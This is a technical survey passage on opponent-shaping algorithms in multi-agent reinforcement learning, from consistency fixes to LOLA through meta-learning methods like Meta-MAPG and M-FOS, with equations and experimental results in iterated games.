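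Willi and colleagues proved, however, that consistent updates can still be arrogant, pushing players away from stable fixed points. In the tandem game at $\eta = 0.1$, the riders settle at $x + y \approx 1.17$ under the solution that higher-order LOLA converges to. That is closer to 1 than LOLA's 1.33, and it cuts the average loss from 0.44 to 0.2. The riders still overshoot, because each finds it worthwhile to push even when it correctly predicts how the other will respond.

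Consistency makes large look-ahead rates usable. In the $xy$ game, LOLA and SOS diverge at any $\eta$ above 1, while every linear consistent rule converges, and does so faster as $\eta$ grows. COLA was also the only method that reliably reached the fair outcome in an ultimatum game, where one player offers a 5–5 or an 8–2 split of $10 and both get nothing if the other player refuses. It did so only at high look-ahead rates. At low rates, every method settled on the unfair split.

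The iterated prisoner's dilemma was harder. At a rate of 0.03, every method led to defection. At a rate of 1, COLA reached close to the best total payoff with a noisy policy that resembled tit-for-tat, but the gap in its equations stayed around 1, so the updates weren't really consistent. That game has only ten parameters. A network that takes two deep networks' weights as input would be far harder to fit, and Willi and colleagues left it to future work.

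*COLA: Consistent Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) also corrected a claim about competitive gradient descent, a 2019 method that solves a simplified version of the game at each step. The paper that introduced the method claimed that its series expansion gives higher-order LOLA. The expansion actually gives higher-order LookAhead, which explains why the method defects in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

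### One policy, many sets of weights

A gradient step depends on how the weights encode the policy. Suppose one player cooperates with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and another cooperates with probability $\sigma(2\theta)$. If both start from the same probability and use the same small learning rate, a gradient step moves the second player's probability four times as far. For a single learner, this mostly changes the speed of learning. In LOLA, it also affects how far player 1 expects the opponent to move, and so how strongly player 1 tries to shape the opponent. This can change which equilibrium the players reach.

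Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this with memory-one policies. They re-encoded each policy so that raising one of its five parameters also lowered the other four log-odds of cooperating by twice as much. The players could still represent all the same policies, but LOLA no longer found tit-for-tat at all. The problem is worse when player 1 uses a fitted model of the opponent, because the model's weights won't match the opponent's.

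Their remedy, proximal LOLA (POLA), measures the size of a step by the change in behaviour. In terms of returns, player 1 chooses new weights $\phi^1$ to maximise

$$V^1\big(\phi^1, \hat\theta^2(\phi^1)\big) - \beta_{\text{out}}\, D(\pi_{\theta^1} \,\|\, \pi_{\phi^1}),$$

where the opponent's predicted response is

$$\hat\theta^2(\phi^1) = \arg\max_{\phi^2}\; V^2(\phi^1, \phi^2) - \beta_{\text{in}}\, D(\pi_{\theta^2} \,\|\, \pi_{\phi^2}).$$

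$D$ measures how differently two policies act, for instance by the average KL divergence over states. Every term depends only on what the policies do, so if each maximum is unique, players that behave alike before the update also behave alike after it. LOLA is the special case that replaces the returns with linear approximations and $D$ with the squared distance between weights.

Solving these problems exactly is usually impossible, so the practical version, POLA-DiCE, takes a fixed number of gradient steps on each. For every step it takes for player 1, it simulates several learning steps for the opponent, using new games each time. With one outer step and no penalties, it reduces to LOLA-DiCE.

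The first test used a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up 1 point and each player receives $f/2$. With $f = 1.33$, each player gets 0.33 if both cooperate, while a lone defector gets 0.67 and a lone cooperator gets −0.33. Zhao and colleagues counted how many of 20 runs found tit-for-tat. LOLA always found it when $f$ was above 1 if the policy was a table of five probabilities. With neural networks, it failed at the lower values of $f$, where the reward for cooperation is smallest. A version of POLA succeeded with both tables and neural networks, and it kept most of its success on the re-encoded policies.

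"Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness" also tested players with recurrent networks that could remember the whole game. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA-DiCE pairs often ended in constant defection, while POLA-DiCE pairs almost always cooperated with each other and still defected against an opponent who always defected. In a 3-by-3 Coin Game, POLA pairs came close to the highest possible cooperative score, while LOLA pairs soon learned to take every coin. Replacing the opponent's weights with a model fitted to its actions made almost no difference in the prisoner's dilemma and slightly reduced cooperation in the Coin Game. The same substitution had removed most of the benefit of the original LOLA.

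POLA needs many simulated games per update and adds several settings to tune. It also keeps LOLA's inconsistency, since each player still predicts an ordinary update for an opponent that is also using POLA. COLA addresses this inconsistency, but its equations use plain gradients and so depend on how the policies are encoded.

### Shaping the opponent's action values

All the methods so far simulate the opponent's learning. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, removed that step by assuming something about how the opponent acts. LOQA, short for learning with opponent Q-learning awareness, supposes that the opponent favours actions with high value to itself:

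$$\hat\pi^2(b \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q^2(s,b)}}{\sum_{b'} e^{Q^2(s,b')}}.$$

$Q^2(s, b)$ is the return that player 2 can expect after action $b$. It depends on how player 1 will respond, so player 1 can change it.

In the two-round prisoner's dilemma from the last section, player 2's value for cooperating exceeds its value for defecting by $-1 + 2\gamma(c - d)$, where $c$ and $d$ are player 1's chances of cooperating in reply to cooperation and to defection. If player 1 ignores the past, this gap is −1 and player 2's predicted cooperation rate is 27%. If player 1 plays tit-for-tat, the gap is 0.92 at $\gamma = 0.96$ and the predicted rate rises to 72%. Player 1 can follow the gradient of this prediction with respect to its own policy without knowing how player 2's network learns.

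The update adds one term to the ordinary policy gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A^1_t\, \nabla_{\theta^1}\big(\log \pi^1(a_t \mid s_t) + \log \hat\pi^2(b_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $A^1_t$ is player 1's advantage. If an opponent's move turned out well for player 1, the second term changes player 1's policy so that the move becomes more valuable to the opponent. LOQA estimates this from the games it has already played, using Loaded DiCE, and needs no second derivatives.

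In the 3-by-3 Coin Game, LOQA agents averaged 0.3 points a step when playing each other, while a pair that always cooperates averages 0.35. They lost only 0.05 a step to an opponent that took every coin. Training took two hours on one GPU, compared with eight for POLA. LOQA agents trained against a pool of up to 10,000 past versions of themselves, which made them more cooperative with each other and harder to exploit.

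Aghajohari and colleagues then enlarged the grid, so that retaliating for a stolen coin takes more moves. Every LOQA run passed their strictest test of cooperation and retaliation on grids up to 6 by 6, and two of three runs passed at 7 by 7. No run of POLA or M-FOS, a method that learns to shape opponents over many updates, passed on a grid larger than 3 by 3. They used the published settings for POLA and M-FOS at every size but gave LOQA a larger batch, so tuning may account for part of the gap. LOQA was also at least ten times faster than the other methods at reaching each threshold they met.

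LOQA works only with a finite list of actions, and it can't be expected to shape an opponent that doesn't act on its values.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified LOQA further. They kept the assumption about the opponent, ignored the sum in the denominator, and found that the whole shaping effect reduces to a change in the advantage:

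$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma \Big(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k\Big) A^2_t.$$

The sum in brackets is how much better than expected the game has gone for player 1 so far, with recent steps counting most. $A^2_t$ is how much better than expected the current step is for player 2, and $\beta$ sets the strength of shaping. The extra term reinforces actions that help player 2 when the game has gone better than expected for player 1, and actions that hurt player 2 when it has gone worse.

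In the prisoner's dilemma, the main thing that makes a round go well for player 1 is player 2's cooperation, so the term rewards returning a favour. Suppose both players currently cooperate half the time and only immediate payoffs count. Cooperating then has an ordinary advantage of −0.5 for player 1 and gives player 2 an advantage of +1. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.96$, the previous round changes the modified advantage of cooperating as follows:

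| Last round (player 1's move first) | Player 1's advantage in that round | Modified advantage of cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| CC | +0.5 | +0.42 |
| DC | +1.5 | +2.26 |
| CD | −1.5 | −3.26 |
| DD | −0.5 | −1.42 |

Player 1 learns to cooperate after player 2 cooperates and to defect after player 2 defects, which is tit-for-tat. Recurrent networks trained with this learning rule on 16-round games ended up close to tit-for-tat.

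Duque and colleagues proved that LOQA's extra term is the same as the one in this formula up to a scaling factor. They also proved that, under a strong assumption about the opponent's network, LOLA's extra term can be written with products of the two players' advantages. Since the modified advantage replaces the ordinary one, it also works inside PPO and with continuous actions.

They also state that the rule never moves players off a Nash equilibrium, but their proof doesn't seem to cover every equilibrium. It relies on player 2 gaining nothing at equilibrium by changing its own action, whereas the extra term also depends on how player 1's action affects player 2. In a repeated stag hunt, both hunters choosing stag 75% of the time is an equilibrium, yet each is better off on average when the other chooses stag. After a good round, the extra term would push a hunter that remembers past rounds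 towards stag. The claim does hold for equilibria where every player chooses one action with certainty, including mutual defection.

The new experiments went beyond the usual small games to include a negotiation game, in which two agents bid between 0 and 5 for items that they value differently and the larger bid gets the larger share. Ordinary PPO agents learned to bid high for everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated with each other, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by an agent that always bid 5.

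The largest test was Commons Harvest, in which seven agents eat apples from six bushes and see only part of the map, as raw pixels. Apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby and never regrow on a bare patch, so greedy agents destroy their own food supply. The evaluation put five copies of the trained agent with two greedy agents. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a well-trained exploiter scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 and the best alternative averaged 0.94. Duque and colleagues followed the benchmark's contest rules and reported the best of ten training runs, so a typical run probably does worse.

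The method takes little compute, which has also made it attractive for larger models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train language models.

### An investment dilemma

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation of 100 years of investment under climate risk. Five companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing emissions, and three investors decide which companies to fund. Spending lowers the chance of heatwaves, floods and droughts for everyone, but the company that spends pays the whole cost.

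The original simulation turned out not to be a social dilemma, although it sounds like one. Even investors who cared almost only about companies' environmental scores produced the same outcome as selfish ones. In a simplified model, a dilemma provably exists only when each dollar of spending reduces the risk enough to make spending worthwhile for the group, but not enough for each company to spend out of self-interest. In the full simulation, behaviour began to differ once spending was 70 times as effective as in the original.

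In this modified version, Advantage Alignment agents ended with more total wealth than any of the PPO agents, including those with environmental incentives. They spent less on mitigation yet reached the same final climate risk, close to the lowest the simulation allows, because they spent mainly when the risk was rising. PPO agents trained on everyone's summed rewards fell behind once there were more than two companies and two investors, presumably because each agent's effect on the total was hard to isolate. Advantage Alignment maintained its performance with up to ten agents.

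The study also suggests that inaccurate critics, as well as reciprocity, may contribute to the cooperation. Early in training, the critic lags behind the improving policy, so rewards keep exceeding its predictions and the sum of past advantages is positive on average. During this period, the extra term encourages agents to help others regardless of what those others have done, much as training on summed rewards would. The effect fades as the critic catches up, but by then the agents may have avoided settling into defection.

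The result is a weak guide to climate policy. The simulation's designers had calibrated the effect of spending to match the estimated cost of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and multiplying that effect by 70 abandons the calibration.

### What each method needs to know about the opponent

The later methods need less access to the opponent, but they also assume more about how it behaves.

| Method | Information about the opponent | Assumption about the opponent |
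|---|---|---|
| LOLA-DiCE | Weights, or a model fitted to its actions; rewards | Takes policy gradient steps of a known size |
| SOS | Weights and exact loss function | Takes a naive gradient step |
| COLA | Weights and exact loss function | Uses the matching consistent update |
| POLA | Weights, or a model of its behaviour with any network design; rewards | Takes steps limited by change in behaviour |
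| LOQA | Actions and rewards | Favours actions in proportion to the exponential of their value |
| Advantage Alignment | Actions and rewards | Same as LOQA, and learns to raise its own return |

LOLA-DiCE and POLA also need a simulator of the game to play out imagined matches against the updated opponent. LOQA and Advantage Alignment learn from matches actually played, using a second critic trained on the opponent's rewards.

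Every method in the table therefore still needs the opponent's rewards, as the original LOLA did. In the original negotiation game, each agent knows only its own valuations. Duque and colleagues made the valuations public in their version because Advantage Alignment would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over PPO.

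## Meta-learning a starting policy for opponents that learn

LOLA and its successors compute at every update how to influence the opponent's next learning step, starting from whatever weights the agent has. Researchers can also train the starting weights so that an agent adapts to a new opponent within a few updates. This is a form of meta-learning, which trains on many tasks so that learning a new one takes little data.

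The standard method is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. For a task $T$ with loss $L_T$, the learner takes an ordinary gradient step from the shared starting weights $\theta$, and MAML chooses $\theta$ to make the loss after that step small:

$$\theta_T' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_T(\theta), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_T L_T(\theta_T').$$

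The best starting point can be far from the best compromise between the tasks. Suppose a model has one weight, and its two tasks have losses $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$ and $0.9(\theta + 1)^2$. Without any adaptation, the total loss is lowest at $\theta = -0.29$. If the learner instead takes one gradient step of size 0.5 on whichever task it gets, it covers half the distance to the best weight in the first task and 90% of it in the second. The best starting weight is then 0.87, close to the solution of the first task, which is slower to learn. The total loss after the step is 0.03 when the learner starts at 0.87 and 0.21 when it starts at −0.29.

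Finn and colleagues tried this on a simulated cheetah and a four-legged ant that had to run forwards or backwards, depending on the task. The meta-learned policies adapted to the required direction after one policy gradient step, based on 20 to 40 episodes. A policy trained on all the tasks at once and then fine-tuned did worse, in some cases worse than a random network.

MAML's gradient passes through another gradient step, so it contains second derivatives. Leaving them out barely changed the results in image classification (48.1% accuracy instead of 48.7% on one test). With a learning opponent, some of those second derivatives describe how the opponent responds, so dropping them does more harm.

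### An opponent as a chain of tasks

In MAML, the task stays the same while the agent adapts to it, but a learning opponent becomes a slightly different task each round. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal et al., 2017) treats the opponent's successive versions as a chain of related tasks. The agent plays $K$ episodes against one version, updates its policy, and is then scored against the next version. Training therefore favours starting weights that, once updated, do well against the next version. This works only if the opponent's next version is partly predictable from its current behaviour.

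Write $\theta_0$ for the starting weights and $\theta_1$ for the weights after one update. Let $\tau_0^k$ be the $k$-th episode against the current opponent, $\tau_1$ an episode against the next version, and $G$ the agent's return. The gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[G(\tau_1)\Big(\nabla_{\theta_0} \log \pi_{\theta_1}(\tau_1) + \sum_k \nabla_{\theta_0} \log \pi_{\theta_0}(\tau_0^k)\Big)\Big].$$

The term with $\pi_{\theta_1}$ is the usual policy gradient for the updated policy, differentiated through the update with respect to the starting weights. The sum gives the starting policy credit for the data it collects. For example, a wrestler's opening test pushes may gain it nothing directly but can produce a better update. The original MAML gradient left this sum out.

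In practice, the agent took three gradient steps between opponents, and the algorithm learned the step sizes together with $\theta_0$. Each update restarted from $\theta_0$ because training often diverged when the agent continued from its latest weights. After training, the agent can't replay an old opponent with its starting policy, so it reuses the episodes it has already played and reweights them by how likely the starting policy was to produce them. Foerster and colleagues used a similar correction for stale replay data.

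### RoboSumo

To test the method, Al-Shedivat and colleagues built RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling match between two robots with much the same rules as the sumo game of Bansal and colleagues. Each robot is an ant with four legs, a bug with six or a spider with eight. The winner gets 2,000 points, the loser loses 2,000, and both lose 1,000 in a draw. Smaller rewards, such as for moving towards the opponent, help early learning. At equal weight the bug beat the spider 90% of the time, so they made the ant and the spider heavier until all match-ups were close to even.

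They also defined the iterated adaptation game, in which two agents play many rounds and may both update their policies between rounds. The main test had 100 rounds of three episodes each. The opponents were policies saved at every iteration of earlier self-play runs. Each opponent began as version 700 and moved up one version per round. Each new version had trained on 90 more episodes than the last, while the agent had only three episodes per round to adapt.

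The meta-learner competed with two other ways of adapting. One was continued PPO training during the match, known as tracking. The other was RL², a recurrent network that also receives its past rewards as input and keeps its memory for the whole match, so it can adapt without changing its weights. All the agents in this comparison had recurrent networks. The table gives the win rates over the last 25 rounds, averaged over the three opponents:

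| Agent's body | RL² | Tracking | Meta-learned updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Bug | 36% | 30% | 45% |
| Spider | 38% | 45% | 47% |

The meta-learner had the highest win rate in eight of the nine match-ups. The margin of error for each match-up was between 4 and 14 percentage points, so the advantage is fairly clear for the ant and doubtful for the spider. A win rate under 50% doesn't mean the agent lost most of its games, because some ended in draws.

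The advantage also depended on data being scarce. With more than 50 episodes per round, tracking learned to compete with the new opponents. The meta-learner's results hardly changed, because it still took only three steps from the same starting point.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues then put 105 trained agents with different bodies, networks, adaptation methods and amounts of training into one population, and played 1,000 iterated games between random pairs. They rated the agents with TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo. The top two, a bug and an ant, both used meta-learned updates, and a bug that used tracking came third. Finally, they copied each agent ten times, removed the losers after each set of 1,000 games and duplicated the winners. After ten generations, meta-learners dominated the population.

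However, the update steps tended to explode early in training, so the researchers clipped them, and the second derivatives made training about ten times slower than for the baselines. The method also failed when opponents changed too fast. In a test with ants, the agent reached non-negative rewards only if its opponent took no more than four learning steps per iteration. In *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kim, Liu and colleagues tried RoboSumo with the default reward weights and could not reproduce the results.

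A conceptual limitation is that the agent could learn to anticipate its opponents' changes but not to influence them, because the opponents' new versions during training came from recordings of earlier self-play. In the population experiment, the opponents did react to each other, but none of the agents had trained to take advantage of that.

### Meta-MAPG

Kim and colleagues removed this restriction with a method they called Meta-MAPG, short for meta-multiagent policy gradient. They refer to the earlier method as Meta-PG. Their training loop has four steps:

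1. Draw a peer at random from a population of starting policies. A peer can be an opponent or a teammate.
2. Let the agent and the peer play $K$ episodes, after which each takes a policy gradient step on its own return.
3. Repeat this for a chain of $L$ updates, so that the peer's later policies depend on how the agent played earlier.
4. Adjust the agent's starting weights to raise its total return over the chain, then draw new peers.

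After training, the agent starts from the learned weights and updates by ordinary policy gradient, using only its own observations and rewards.

Write $\theta_k^1$ and $\theta_k^2$ for the agent's and the peer's weights after $k$ updates, and $\tau_k$ for the episodes they play with those weights. For the return after $m$ updates, the gradient with respect to the starting weights $\theta_0^1$ is

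$$\mathbb{E}\Big[G^1(\tau_m)\,\nabla_{\theta_0^1}\Big(\underbrace{\log \pi(\tau_0 \mid \theta_0^1)}_{\text{current policy}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{m} \log \pi(\tau_k \mid \theta_k^1)}_{\text{own learning}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{m} \log \pi(\tau_k \mid \theta_k^2)}_{\text{peer learning}}\Big)\Big].$$

The current-policy term covers the first episodes, including their value as data for learning. The own-learning term measures how the starting weights $\theta_0^1$ affect the agent's later policies. The peer learns from games against the agent, so these weights also affect the peer's later policies, and the peer-learning term measures that effect.

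Meta-PG has the current-policy and own-learning terms but treats the peer's learning as an external factor. LOLA has a term similar to peer learning but no own-learning term. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) shows how both fit one general problem. Meta-MAPG learns a starting point for a chain of updates, while LOLA takes a single gradient step from the current weights, looking one update ahead.

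The $xy$ game, which Kim and colleagues used with a step size of 0.75 and a chain of one update, shows what goes wrong without the peer-learning term. Suppose player 2 starts at $y = 0.4$, or 70% heads. If player 1 starts at $x = 0$, one step each takes the players to $x = 0.3$ and $y = 0.4$, and player 1 earns 0.12. For any starting $x$, player 2's updated $y$ is $0.4 - 0.75x$. Meta-PG treats this updated $y$ as fixed and raises player 1's starting $x$ as long as the updated $y$ is positive. It stops at $x = 0.53$, where player 2's step takes it to 50/50 and player 1 earns nothing, compared with 0.12 before meta-learning.

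The full gradient also includes what player 1 loses by teaching player 2 to show tails. Following it leads to $x = 0.12$, where player 1 earns 0.13.

### What Meta-MAPG agents learned

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Kim and colleagues drew peers from 480 random memory-one policies, holding back 40 for testing. Half the policies leaned towards cooperation, with a chance of cooperating between 0.5 and 1 in every situation, and the other half leaned towards defection. Each chain had seven updates, and each episode lasted 150 rounds.

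The baselines, including Meta-PG and LOLA-DiCE, learned to start by defecting. This earned high rewards at first, but the peer soon learned to defect too. Meta-MAPG agents cooperated at first and defected later, while the peer was still trying to cooperate. Their total reward over the chain was 13.8, compared with 6.1 for Meta-PG. Against peers unlike those in training, Meta-MAPG scored 11.1 and Meta-PG scored 7.6.

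The agent here kept its peer cooperative for longer to exploit it, but rewards still tended to fall with each update as the peer learned to defect. A starting policy that maximises one agent's return over seven updates doesn't necessarily lead to lasting cooperation.

The results in rock-paper-scissors were similar. Against peers with a bias towards one action, the baselines won the early games, which quickly taught the peers to play each action a third of the time. Meta-MAPG agents lost slightly in the first two sets of games and won more in the later ones. They also did best with three and four players, though every method's results worsened as the number of players grew. In ablation tests, removing either the own-learning or the peer-learning term made the agents clearly worse.

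The cooperative test split a simulated cheetah between two agents, one controlling the three back-leg joints and the other the three front-leg joints. Both earned reward for running right, but the teammate had previously learned to run left. Meta-MAPG did about as well as Meta-PG. Kim and colleagues explain that a teammate with the same reward is already learning to do what the agent wants, so there is little to gain from influencing it. Learning to adapt still helped, since Meta-MAPG and Meta-PG both beat LOLA-DiCE and plain policy gradient.

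In these experiments, only one agent had meta-learned starting weights. In *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies*, Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu (2026) considered the case where every agent chooses them. They define a meta-Nash equilibrium as a set of starting policies where no agent can raise its expected return after adaptation by changing only its own starting policy.

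Their algorithm can use MAML almost unchanged because it applies to potential games, in which one function captures every agent's incentives. In simulated highway merging with nine vehicles, its policies adapted faster than conventionally pretrained ones. However, the algorithm saves computation by dropping the second derivatives, which include the effect of each driver's starting policy on how the others learn.

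### Why the chains stay short

Meta-MAPG needs the peer's weights during training. Kim and colleagues tested a version that fits a model to the peer's actions instead, as LOLA can, and it scored lower than the full method but still beat Meta-PG. Both versions assume that the peer learns by policy gradient. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) counts Meta-MAPG among the methods that need access to the opponent's reward and learning algorithm.

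The gradients are also noisy. Smaller batches make the peer's updates more random and therefore harder to predict and influence. Cutting the number of episodes between updates from 64 towards 4 generally lowered Meta-MAPG's performance, though it remained the best method. Different peers can also pull the starting weights in opposite directions, since the right response to a cooperator may be wrong for a defector. The researchers used a separate technique to reduce such conflicts.

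The longest chain had seven updates, and the cheetah experiment had only two. Long chains are hard because every update can amplify the effect of the ones before it. In the $xy$ game with a step size of 0.75, each joint update multiplies the effect of a small change in the starting weights by $\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$. The effect is 4.8 times as large after seven updates and about five billion times as large after 100. With a step size of 0.1, the effect would be only 1.6 times as large after 100 updates, but the agents would learn far less.

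*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this explosion as a general problem of differentiating through long training runs, made worse when the gradient also passes through the opponent's learning. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) likewise calls looking many steps ahead this way intractable, because the higher-order gradients are hard to estimate.

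### Aiming at where learning ends

A short chain can reward the wrong behaviour, because influencing an opponent often lowers reward now and raises it only later. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to attend a concert together but disagree about which one. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer et al., 2022) pairs an agent that prefers Bach with a Q-learner that initially favours Stravinsky. If the agent insists on Bach, it earns nothing until the Q-learner switches, and 2 per round after that.

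Suppose that giving in earns 1 a round immediately. With a discount of 0.96, insisting on Bach pays only if the Q-learner switches within 16 rounds. Their method, FURTHER, removes the discount and maximises the average reward over an infinitely long run:

$$\max_{\theta^1} \lim_{T \to \infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t^1\Big].$$

This average depends only on the behaviour the players eventually settle into, however long that takes. That behaviour can be a repeating cycle as well as a set of fixed policies, since the average can also be taken over a cycle.

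In FURTHER, each agent uses the opponent's actions to train a network that infers the opponent's hidden policy and how it is changing. The agent doesn't differentiate through the opponent's updates. A critic then learns the long-run value of each action given that inference. To keep the problem manageable, the agent looks for one fixed policy with the best long-run effect on the other agents, rather than a good starting policy or a learning rule.

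In Bach or Stravinsky, FURTHER consistently led the Q-learner to choose Bach. LILI, a similar method that maximises discounted return, often ended up playing Stravinsky. Raising LILI's discount towards 1 made its learning unstable without solving the problem. In a version of RoboSumo where two ants both learn throughout, FURTHER won 60.6% of games against LILI and 63.9% against MASAC, which uses a centralised critic and does not account for the opponent's learning.

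These are moderate advantages in a zero-sum contest. The theory also assumes that every agent's updates contain random noise that gradually fades, so that the long-run outcome doesn't depend on where the agents started. Real training runs are finite, but the objective doesn't reward reaching a good outcome sooner. In practice, though, FURTHER's value estimates partly reflect rewards earned along the way.

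### Changing which equilibrium the learners reach

Kim and colleagues designed Meta-MAPG to adapt quickly. In May 2026, Shcherbinin and colleagues used its gradient to study equilibrium selection. They treated it as the ordinary policy gradient plus two corrections, one for own-learning and one for peer-learning, and asked which correction moves learners into a better basin of attraction.

They expected it to be the peer-learning correction. At an equilibrium, an agent's gradient with respect to its own policy is zero, so the own-learning correction disappears too. The peer-learning correction generally doesn't disappear, because the agent's return still depends on what the others do.

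The stag hunt shows how this works. With the payoffs used earlier (4 each if both hunt stag, 3 for hare, 0 for hunting stag alone), let $p$ and $q$ be the two hunters' probabilities of choosing stag. Hunter 1's naive gradient is $4q - 3$. Hunter 1 gains $4p$ per unit increase in $q$, and each unit increase in $p$ raises hunter 2's gradient by 4. With a look-ahead rate of $\eta$, a LOLA-style peer term therefore gives

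$$4q - 3 + 16\eta p.$$

At $\eta = 0.1$, two hunters who both use this gradient end up hunting stag if their starting probabilities add up to more than 1.07, instead of 1.5. This raises the share of starting points that lead to stag from 12.5% to 43%.

Shcherbinin and colleagues measured this share on a 21-by-21 grid of starting policies. It rose from 27.0% with policy gradient to 42.6% with Meta-MAPG. The exact share depends on the payoffs and on how the weights encode the probabilities, so their 27.0% isn't comparable with the one eighth above. They also ran each part of the gradient separately, with 100 random seeds in each game:

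| Update | Stag hunt: both choose stag | Iterated prisoner's dilemma: cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own learning only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer learning only | 42% | 32% |
| With both (Meta-MAPG) | 42% | 37% |

The own-learning term made no difference in either game. The gap between 32% and 37% is well within the margin of error, so the peer-learning term accounts for essentially all of the improvement. Larger steps don't explain the result either, because policy gradient with its learning rate scaled up to match stayed at 27.2% in the stag hunt. Even with the peer term, more than 60% of the prisoner's dilemma runs failed to reach cooperation.

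Shcherbinin and colleagues' proof requires the peer term to pull towards the chosen equilibrium when the policies are near it. They didn't measure this directly, but instead checked the direction of the first correction at each point on the stag hunt grid. On average, it pointed closely towards both hunters choosing stag, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 (1 would be a perfect match). Every starting point that had led to stag under policy gradient still did so.

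Like LOLA's shaping term in the tandem game, the peer term shifts the point where the learners settle, so Shcherbinin and colleagues fade it out once the learners are in the right basin, which they call "shape then cool". In the stag hunt, fading the term out made no measurable difference. Over 80 runs, 42.5% reached stag with fading and 41.25% without it, compared with 31.25% for policy gradient. This is probably because each hunter makes the same choice every time at both equilibria, which puts them at the limits of the strategy space, where the peer term can't push the learners any further. A game with a partly random equilibrium would be a better test.

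The preliminary experiments with neural networks combined PPO with an approximate version of the corrections and ran each variant 25 times on each task. In a cooking game where two players on opposite sides of a counter must pass ingredients to each other, the peer-only variant had the highest average score (4.77, against 3.10 for independent PPO). But one of its runs scored 117, and the other 24 totaled about 2. The median score was zero for every variant.

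Fading out the correction at a fixed time did even worse, and none of those 25 runs learned the task. In three particle-world games the variants hardly differed. In a neural version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every run ended in mutual defection, with or without the peer term.

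## Treating the opponent's whole learning run as a game, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Chris Lu, Timon Willi and two colleagues at the University of Oxford introduced M-FOS in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. An M-FOS agent learns by trial and error how to steer an opponent through 100 updates, without the derivatives that had limited Meta-MAPG to short chains of updates.

### The meta-game

M-FOS treats the opponent's learning run as a game of its own, the meta-game. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the two levels compare as follows:

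| | Original game | Meta-game |
|---|---|---|
| One step | One round | One episode, then the opponent's update |
| State | Both players' last moves | Both players' policies in the last episode |
| Action | Cooperate or defect | The shaper's policy for the next episode |
| Reward | The round's payoff | The episode's return |
| Full length | One episode | A learning run of 100 episodes |

Write $\phi^1_t$ and $\phi^2_t$ for the two policies in episode $t$, and $f$ for the opponent's learning rule. The shaper has a network $\pi_\theta$, the meta-policy, which picks its next policy. Training adjusts $\theta$ to maximise

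$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} V^1(\phi^1_t, \phi^2_t)\Big], \qquad \phi^1_{t+1} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \phi^1_t, \phi^2_t), \qquad \phi^2_{t+1} = f(\phi^1_t, \phi^2_t).$$

With memory-one policies, the meta-policy takes in ten numbers and puts out five.

This setup removes the non-stationarity that naive learners face. The opponent's policy still changes after every episode, but it is now part of the state. The opponent's learning rule is part of the environment and stays fixed. The shaper therefore has a single-agent problem that it can solve by sampling, without knowing the opponent's rewards or how $f$ works.

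Matching pennies shows what a shaper can gain. In the $xy$ game, suppose a naive player 2 starts at $y = 0.05$ and updates by $y' = y - s\,x$ with $s = 0.1$, while player 1 can choose any $x$ between −1 and 1 before each episode. Player 1 plays $x = 1$, earns 0.05 and pushes $y$ to −0.05. It then plays $x = -1$, earns 0.05 again and pushes $y$ back to 0.05.

Player 1 can repeat this forever. Each step changes $y^2$ by $-2s\,xy + s^2x^2$, and over a full cycle these changes add up to zero, so player 1's average payoff is $s/2$ times the average of $x^2$. This average payoff can't exceed 0.05 here, and it would double if player 2 learned twice as fast. No fixed $x$ earns anything in the long run, because player 2 learns the reply to it.

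Lu and colleagues trained the meta-policy in two ways, with PPO and with a genetic algorithm, which makes thousands of randomly altered copies of a network, scores each copy and builds the next generation from the best. Each generation had 2,048 copies, and each copy played 128 learning runs of 100 updates, for a total of 262,144 runs. This takes little compute in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where a formula gives the return. But the shaper needs an opponent that it can restart from scratch for every run, and few opponents outside a simulator can be restarted this way.

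### Extortion

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS found strategies of a kind that Press and Dyson had discovered by algebra in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012). Until then, it was widely assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair split on the other player.

Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability $c$ after player 2 has cooperated, and never cooperates after player 2 has defected. If player 2 cooperates in a share $k$ of the rounds, player 1 cooperates in a share $ck$. With the payoffs used so far, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2, so over a long game the average scores are

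$$V^1 = -2 + (2 - c)\,k, \qquad V^2 = -2 + (2c - 1)\,k.$$

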